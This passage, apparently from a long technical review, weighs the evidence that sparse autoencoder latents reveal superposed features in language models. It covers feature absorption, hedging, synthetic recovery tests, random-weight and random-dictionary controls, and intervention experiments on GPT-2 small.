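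Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem does not rule out the larger dictionary, because it applies only when every pair of features occurs together somewhere in the data, and no input here has two colors.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on a smaller problem of this type, with two sets of two features and one feature from each set in every input. They first trained a ReLU toy model to store the four features in two dimensions, and it put the two members of each set at opposite ends of an axis. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to pairs of features. Changing the learning rate or the penalty rarely made them learn the individual features instead.

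The L1 penalty explains this result. Suppose the strengths of the two active features, a and b, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With latents along the axes, the penalty is a + b, which averages 1. With latents along the diagonals, the penalty for reconstructing the same vector is √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

A commenter on the post argued that the diagonals are the natural directions of such data. One of the researchers agreed that in their first dataset, where the two strengths were always equal, the true features were not the ones the team had intended. The same objection applies to the colors and shapes, since no color appears without a shape. We can't tell from the activations alone whether the layer represents two features, "blue" and "square", or one, "blue square". That depends on whether later layers use the color separately from the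 shape.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs had only one active feature. The SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. By the calculation above, latents along the axes have a lower average penalty on these data, about 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. The remaining failures therefore probably come from the training process, not from the penalty.

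The researchers expected SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large, because there are then many more pairs than features and each pair is rare. Whether SAEs do so depends on the dictionary size. A dictionary with 20 latents can't give each of 100 pairs its own latent, but a dictionary with 100 latents can, and the penalty still favors doing so.

### Fifty variables and many animals

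A thought experiment from an online forum extends the problem to continuous quantities. In it, a transformer draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the later layers draw the animal from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might learn one latent for giraffes and another for elephants. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes.

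A sparse autoencoder could have far more interpretable latents than the layer has dimensions, even though the layer represents only fifty quantities. The later layers do not use "giraffe" as a variable. If someone set the fifty quantities to values that suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

The sparsity penalty discourages giving each of the fifty numbers its own latent, because they are all active at once. If each number has a value of 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the penalty is 50 with separate latents and √50, or about 7, with a single latent for that particular animal.

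Another participant replied that a language model does many different tasks, roughly one at a time. Text rarely involves the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the syntax of a Rust program all at once. The model doesn't have enough dimensions to give every task's variables their own, and most would be unused at any moment, so it should reuse dimensions across tasks. An SAE that must cover all the tasks may also have too few features to represent a thousand animals separately, and may learn the fifty numbers instead.

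This reply is a good reason to expect superposition in language models, but it rests on the number of tasks rather than on SAE findings. Limited space also creates the least pressure in the largest dictionaries, which produce the highest feature counts. GPT-2 clearly has more than one task, so the thought experiment is most relevant to small groups of latents that deal with one subject.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

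Extra latents are not always meaningful combinations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. At one attention head, their SAEs split each of these two cases into many latents, often ten or more. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common.

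To see whether this can happen without any hidden structure, they built data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Each vector is μ or −μ, where μ has length 2, plus independent normal noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The ideal SAE has two latents, one pointing toward the center of each cluster. SAEs with only two latents learned this solution when the penalty had a suitable weight.

The researchers then built an SAE with 1,000 latents without training it. They drew its encoder directions at random from a scaled-down version of the data and tuned only the scale. This SAE had a lower total loss than the best version of the ideal SAE at every penalty weight they tried. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample does not explain the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents, those SAEs also used many of their latents.

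Extra latents lower the loss by reconstructing some of the noise. The average squared length of a vector is 104, of which the cluster centers contribute 4 and the noise contributes 100, so a perfect description of the clusters still leaves 96% of the squared length unexplained.

GPT-2's activations are much less noisy by this standard, since Bloom's SAEs explain more than 90% of their variance with relatively few active latents. The two clusters are therefore a poor model of the activations as a whole, but they may be a better model of what remains after an SAE has captured the main structure. Additional latents could then lower the loss without matching any feature. Such latents would also be hard to describe, so many should receive low interpretability ratings, unlike the latents for blue squares and giraffes.

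### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong directions even when it has the right number of latents. This happens when one feature implies another, such as when the feature for the word "short" implies the feature for starting with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short". The two are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature has a value of 1 when it is active. Consider an SAE with two latents:

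z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂)·x), with dictionary direction w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂·x), with dictionary direction w₂ + δw₁

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the degree of absorption. At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature.

- On another word that starts with S, x = w₁. The latent values are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is w₁.
- On "short", x = w₁ + w₂. The latent values are z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which is again exact.

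The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, so training pushes δ toward 1. When δ = 1, the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short", and the latent for "short" adds both directions to the reconstruction.

In this calculation, the second dictionary direction grows longer than one as δ increases. Many SAEs keep all dictionary directions at length one, so z₂ must rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The total L1 penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. The earlier example of jazz and music showed that activations do not determine the direction of a dependent feature, and here the L1 penalty favors the wrong direction.

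Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two correctly. The effect weakened but persisted when the broader feature varied in strength, or when the narrower one occurred without it 5% of the time.

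With full absorption, the dictionary directions of the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the features themselves are perpendicular. So dictionary directions that overlap far more than random ones are not evidence that the model's own features overlap.

The same pattern appears in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which activates a separate latent for that word. The "short" latent's component along the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth the size of the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent's contribution made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent, removing the rest had little effect.

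*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or a lower L0. Its synthetic data are far simpler than a language model's activations, with only four features of mostly fixed strength. But SAEs trained on these data make a specific error that real SAEs also make, so the data are more informative about real SAEs than the two clusters are. The tests on language models cover only first-letter features, so they don't show how common absorption is among other features.

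### Hedging and the wrong L0

An SAE with too few latents, or too few active at once, tends to mix features that often occur together, which researchers call feature hedging. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂, each has a value of 1 when active, and feature 2 is active on 80% of the inputs where feature 1 is. The SAE can use only one latent on those inputs. If the latent adds w₁, the average squared error is 0.8. If it adds w₁ + 0.8w₂, the error is 0.04 when both features are active and 0.64 when only feature 1 is, for an average of 0.16. The mixed direction has the lower error, although it matches neither feature.

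Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an L0 only slightly below the correct value is enough to make an SAE mix correlated features. They used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active per input. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up part of the shared feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

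A larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features |
| 11 | The latents match the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and an SAE that used the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would reject the one with the true directions.

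These data have half as many features as dimensions, so superposition cannot have caused the mixing. The average overlap between dictionary directions was also lowest at the correct L0. Like absorption, hedging can create overlap in the dictionary that does not exist between the features.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by measuring how strongly dictionary directions line up with arbitrary activation vectors, since directions that mix many features should line up with more of these vectors. On synthetic data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the estimate was about 200 to 250, and SAEs with an L0 in that range also did best on probing tasks. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

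The researchers did not test GPT-2, a smaller model that may need fewer active latents. But Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small average at most 71 active latents, so hedging is a real possibility. The estimate is also limited because no single L0 seems to suit every latent. In one Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer while others mixed more features.

### Recovery when the data do use superposition

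In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found that SAEs could recover the features of synthetic data with superposition. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the synthetic results that they planned further experiments. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), Sharkey reported that the plots for synthetic data and for an even smaller language model were much more alike than the team had first thought. Nobody knew that model's true features, though, so the similar plots are only weak evidence that the SAE had found them.

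Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that earlier synthetic tests typically had only about two latents per dimension, far fewer than SAEs for language models. They generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, the same ratio as in Bloom's SAEs. Features were active independently, with an average of 20 active per input and moderately varying strengths. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20). They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

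They compared TopK SAEs with three other types. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. All features were equally common in one dataset, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
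|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions explains about 12% of an arbitrary vector by itself, so a well-chosen set of 20 can explain most of it.

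Poor recovery therefore does not refute superposition. The data contain 32 features per dimension, but a researcher who used only BatchTopK would have found three features. Dictionary size is no better as evidence, because the BatchTopK SAE had as many latents as the data had features, yet almost none of the latents matched a feature.

When features had unequal frequencies, even a recovery rate of 7% meant 224 of the 3,200 features, more than twice the number of dimensions, and the TopK SAE recovered almost 1,400. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If GPT-2's features were similar, an SAE could find more true directions than there are dimensions while missing most of the rare features. Researchers would still need to tell which latents were correct. This is easy on synthetic data, where the features are known, but there is no established way to do it for GPT-2.

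Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their features are independent and real ones are not. That is plausible for absorption and hedging, which both depend on features occurring together. But their features may also be more crowded than GPT-2's, which would make recovery from their data harder. For d features with k active, compressed sensing requires a width that grows with k ln(d/k). This expression is about 101 for their data, which has a width of 100. If GPT-2 small had 24,576 features with 71 active, the highest average in Bloom's SAEs, the expression would be about 415, well below the model's width of 768. The required width also depends on a constant that multiplies the expression, so this comparison doesn't show that features can be recovered from GPT-2, only that they might be less crowded than the synthetic ones.

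The team also used SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose synthetic data include structured correlations. These should make the data more like real text, but the researchers caution that nobody knows how to choose them without arbitrary assumptions.

Makelov and colleagues based their synthetic data on measurements from GPT-2 small. They studied the query of one attention head, a vector of 64 numbers that determines which earlier tokens the head reads from. In sentences about Mary and John, this vector contains information about both the name that appears once and the name that appears twice. Removing information about either name changed the model's preference between the two by a similar amount, so the model uses both.

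For the name that appears once, the SAEs had a matching latent for almost all of the 216 names in the dataset. For the repeated name, they had one for at most 22, even after the researchers varied the dictionary size, the penalty and the length of training. The vectors for repeated names were slightly shorter, which the researchers suspected was the cause. When they subtracted part of the other name's contribution from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

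The researchers then generated synthetic vectors in 64 dimensions. Each was the sum of two random directions, one from a set of longer vectors and one from a set of shorter vectors, with lengths matched to those in GPT-2. Each set had as many directions as the dataset had names, so the two sets together had almost seven directions per dimension. The SAEs easily found latents for the longer directions but did worse on the shorter ones. The gap shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers accepted looser matches, which suggests that the SAEs had partly detected the shorter directions without isolating them.

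## Tests on random networks and random dictionaries

In a negative control, researchers apply a method to something that lacks what the method is supposed to find. A language model with random weights, for example, has learned no features. If an SAE trained on it scores as well as one trained on a normal model, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the scores can't show that latents match learned features.

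Such a result would weaken the premise that each interpretable latent is a feature of the trained model, and the argument from feature counts depends on that premise. It would not refute superposition, because a random network may still represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to B randomized models and computes

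p = (1 + number of randomized models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + B)

With one randomized model, the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 randomized models. SAE studies usually use far fewer, because each randomized model needs its own SAEs. The type of randomization also matters. Among other methods, the paper suggests rotating the activations at random, but this would not test an SAE, because the SAE can rotate its dictionary to match.

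### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active per token. The researchers compared each trained model with four altered versions:

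- the model's own weights from before training
- random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained input embeddings and output weights left in place
- the trained model, with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs

The noise version checks the scoring method. A word gets a different vector every time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently, and scores should be near chance.

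A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a text. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that SAEs for a one-layer transformer got worse when they shuffled its weights. The gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

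Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and each of its SAEs has 262,144 latents. If the 100 sampled latents are typical, an SAE could have far more interpretable latents than the model has dimensions, even when the model has learned nothing. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a latent is a learned feature.

Unlike the latents in the trained models, those in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. One latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to "trainers", whether the text meant sports coaches, running shoes or training simulators. Another, in a version with random weights, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Such latents are easy to describe, which explains their high scores.

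Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activity. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The researchers therefore claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show the difference, not that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

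### Superposition without training

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the interpretable latents in random models. The text may already contain superposed structure that random weights preserve, or the random weights may create it.

The first explanation follows from simple algebra. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of sparse values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

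Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The output contains the same sparse values along new directions, so an SAE may be able to find them there too.

Token identities are the clearest case. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If each token were assigned a random unit vector, the largest cosine between any two would be about 0.23. Because only one token occurs at each position, a readout could measure the residual vector along every token's direction, apply a threshold of 0.5 and identify the token without error. If token identities count as features, this is superposition with a packing degree of 65 before any training. This doesn't show how a trained model represents the concepts it computes in later layers.

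To test the second explanation, the researchers generated sparse data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and passed it through a small MLP with random weights. Before the MLP, SAEs reconstructed the data much more sparsely than normally distributed noise with the same mean and spread. After the MLP, the difference was small because the noise had also become easier to reconstruct sparsely. A random MLP can therefore produce activations that an SAE can reconstruct sparsely, even when its input has no features.

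The experiment doesn't show that the random MLP created superposition. The researchers used sparse reconstruction as a stand-in for superposition, but whether sparse reconstruction implies superposition is the question at issue. They also leave open which explanation accounts for their results on transformers.

### Dictionaries held near random directions

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests showed that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery, also tested SAEs with random parts on real language models. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

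- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder still train.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the trained ones on three tests. On automated interpretability, which measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict whether a text activates it, they scored 0.87 against 0.90. On sparse probing, which predicts a known property from a single latent, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, where an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

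These figures combine the best results of different restricted SAEs. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active on average:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

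No single restricted SAE matches the trained one in every column. The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the model, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

With three training runs per condition, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the restricted SAEs in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing, and all 30 on explained variance. The restricted SAEs are therefore better described as close to the trained ones than equal to them.

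Shi and colleagues point out that the editing comparison is informative at only one of the three tested sites, layer 12. The editing score averages success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a restricted SAE could match them without editing anything.

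### What the restricted dictionaries still learn

Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both kinds of restricted decoder still allow the encoder to train, so a latent can learn to respond to measurements, for instance, while its dictionary direction stays random. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. The high scores therefore cast more doubt on the dictionary directions than on whether the latents respond to real structure in the activations.

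The soft-frozen decoder can also change more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation is for an exact match, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 with the feature could still be useful.

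The editing score was lower when the random directions had less freedom to move. It was 0.73 with a minimum cosine of 0.8, 0.71 with 0.9, 0.68 with 0.95, and 0.56 when the directions could not move at all. Small learned changes therefore seem to produce much of the improvement over fixed random directions.

Ordinary SAEs may also rely on small changes to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues tracked one SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, most of its dictionary directions were still close to where they started, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

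The soft-frozen SAEs pose the most serious problem for the feature count. At layer 12 of Gemma they have 73,728 latents, and the sampled latents are nearly as interpretable as those of a trained SAE, even though every latent's direction is still mostly random. The number of interpretable latents would greatly exceed the number of dimensions, but it could not be the number of feature directions in Gemma.

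However, Shi and colleagues note that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

### Patterns in random directions

People also find meaning in random directions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the 768 coordinates of BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For a given coordinate or random direction, they collected the ten sentences from a dataset whose vectors extended furthest along it. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen this way or at random.

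| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real but depended on the dataset. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates. Across the four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

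Their main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out different sentences in each. This could explain why some latents with random encoders are interpretable too.

The BERT study covers only the strongest examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues' ratings covered each latent's whole range of activity. SAE latents clearly outscored random directions in the early layers that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The BERT result is therefore mainly a reason to distrust lists of top examples from a single dataset.

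### Chess and Othello

Random models do much worse when the test concerns something a model has to compute. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models receive only a list of moves, so they must compute the position of the pieces. Each model had 512 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

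The researchers listed every combination of piece and square, 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single latent for each combination. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of cases it detects. Board reconstruction uses latents that were at least 95% reliable on one set of games to predict the positions in another. The table gives the best results for each method.

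| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The difference between the random and trained models is strong evidence that SAEs can find information a model has learned to compute. But the trained SAEs had a clear latent for only some of the properties, while linear probes could read nearly all of them.

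Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language. Most concepts in language are rare, and this sparsity already corresponds to meaning in the text, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. The type of test probably matters too, because a latent for a single token can get a high interpretability score but cannot identify the piece on a square that several earlier moves have affected.

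Even tests with known answers need controls for simple cues. Shi and colleagues describe a check at layer 1 of the chess model, where probes find little information about the board. SAE latents still reached a reconstruction score of 0.52, because many pieces were on their starting squares. Excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

The chess model also suggests a way to study superposition directly, since the linear probes read 768 properties from 512 dimensions. These counts do not yet measure the degree of packing, because the properties are strongly related (a square can hold only one piece) and a probe can classify rare properties correctly while estimating their values poorly.

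### Newer controls

Several controls from 2026 also separate learned structure from random structure. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. In versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with random weights, its unsupervised search returned only one candidate in 600 attempts, which was incoherent. The paper attributes the random models' remaining above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' first explanation.

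*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a random one that also has 131,072 latents and a similar average number of active latents. On tasks that match entries between biomedical vocabularies, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The comparison is imperfect because 11% of the random latents never activated in the sample used to set their threshold.

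Checking whether latents recur across SAE training runs can also reveal that a network is random. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies this check to a physics model. SAEs for an untrained copy of the model left at most 3.7% of the variance unexplained, but only 0.1% to 4.8% of their latents recurred in other runs.

A control in the same paper comes closer to removing superposition by shuffling each of the model's 128 coordinates separately across tokens, which destroys any feature spread over several coordinates. SAEs with 8 or 32 latents per dimension still explained 84% to 98% of the variance, and up to 32% of their latents recurred across runs. SAEs with many more latents than dimensions can therefore give good sparse reconstructions, and even learn some of the same latents in different runs, without overlapping feature directions.

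Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compare the dictionary directions themselves. For n directions in m dimensions, they calculate the average squared interference under the best linear readout and divide it by the lowest value possible for any dictionary of that size:

ratio = m / (n(n − m)) × (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_n − n)

Here hᵢ is the leverage of direction i, which is low when other directions crowd the same part of the space. The ratio is 1 when every direction has the same leverage. Random directions had ratios of 1.0000 to 1.0005. In 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, the ratio ran from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The researchers also trained SAEs on a randomly initialized copy of a small language model. At all ten layers they compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065.

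Training a language model therefore seems to make its SAE's directions more uneven, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. More uneven directions don't necessarily mean more features, because the ratio would also rise if an SAE gave one feature two latents and another feature only one. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have a ratio of 1, but if two directions coincide and the third is perpendicular to them, the ratio is 4/3.

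## Interventions on latents

Comparisons with random networks test whether latents reflect anything a model has learned. But a latent could pass such a test even if the model never used the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector along the latent's dictionary direction, letting the model finish its computation and measuring how the output changes. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, with successful probes near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

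Interventions can answer the objection that the feature count includes many latents that describe patterns the model does not use. They are less useful against the objection that latents split or combine a smaller set of features.

### Names in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues took their sentences about Mary and John from the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier work had traced the task to 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in about 99% of test sentences.

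The researchers knew the attributes, so they could build a dictionary without an SAE. For each value of an attribute, such as "Mary appears once", they averaged a head's activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one per attribute. Each dictionary has about 500 vectors, and a head's activation has 64 dimensions.

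They tested this supervised dictionary in three ways:

- **Sufficiency:** They replaced the activations of a group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained.
- **Necessity:** They removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error. The preference should then fall about as far as it does with the average alone.
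- **Sparse control:** They changed one attribute by subtracting one vector and adding another, for instance to replace Mary with Alice. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Alice.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, so the researchers used it as a benchmark for SAEs. SAE latents have no labels, so for each edit the researchers searched for the latents to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the target.

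In this search, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could make any edit by swapping a single latent, but the swap would replace the whole activation instead of one attribute. To detect such cases, the researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

They trained some SAEs only on activations from these sentences and others on general web text. The task-specific SAEs with an L1 penalty passed the sufficiency and necessity tests but gave much poorer control than the supervised dictionary. Two newer types, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), came close to the supervised dictionary even when an edit removed one latent and added another.

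The general SAEs did worse on all three tests, and sometimes changing 32 latents was not enough to make an edit. The researchers tried only the L1 type on web text, so a newer type might do better. The feature count relies on general SAEs, but the best results come from SAEs trained on a few sentence templates that vary little except in the names, their order, the places and the objects.

Edits with the task-specific SAEs were much less successful when the dictionary directions were frozen at random values, though freezing them had barely lowered interpretability scores in other models. The drop in successful edits is better evidence than those scores that the learned directions matter to the computation. A smaller experiment on GPT-2 small used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Swapping two latents at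 each of seven heads gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

These results don't require more features than dimensions. The researchers edited whole groups of heads together, and the group that outputs the name has 11 heads with 64 dimensions each. About 500 vectors have to overlap in a single head, but the group's 704 dimensions are enough to hold them without overlap.

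The same edits are also possible with dictionaries of different sizes. Makelov and colleagues built a second supervised dictionary with separate vectors for each name in first and second place, which nearly doubles the number of vectors. Let u be the original vector for Mary as the name that appears once, v the vector for John as the repeated name, and p the vector for their order. The larger dictionary can split p between the two names:

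(u + ½p) + (v + ½p) = u + v + p

Both dictionaries then give the same activation. In GPT-2 small, the smaller dictionary's reconstructions explained 91% to 100% of the variance in the larger one's, depending on the type of head and activation. Either dictionary can be used to change the order, though it takes one swap with the smaller and two with the larger.

SAEs can inflate the number much further. At one head, for example, they split the order of the names over ten or more latents. SAEs trained from different starting points or on different data split it in similar ways more often than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the split. Even if editing each of these latents changed the model's answer, they would all belong to one attribute.

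### Training for effect on the output

A standard SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it may spend latents on variation that has little effect on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the output instead. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers and minimized

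loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

Here y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, ŷ is its distribution when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty, with weight φ. The language model's weights stay fixed.

An SAE trained this way could produce the right output through computations that the model does not normally perform. To discourage this, a third type of SAE was also trained to keep the activations at all later layers close to their normal values. The table compares layer 6 SAEs that each started with 46,080 latents and have similar effects on prediction loss.

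| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third SAE needed far fewer latents than the standard one, and its latents were at least as interpretable. So some of the standard SAE's latents probably describe detail that matters little for prediction. But 15,000 live latents is still about 20 per dimension, so such detail is unlikely to explain the whole surplus of latents over dimensions.

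This doesn't rule out compound latents such as the one for blue squares. They reproduce the activation exactly, so they also leave the output unchanged, and the sparsity penalty still favors them.

Braun and colleagues could also reduce the number of live latents by raising the learning rate, up to a point, with little loss of performance. When the random seed changed, SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different latents, while the other two types were much more consistent.

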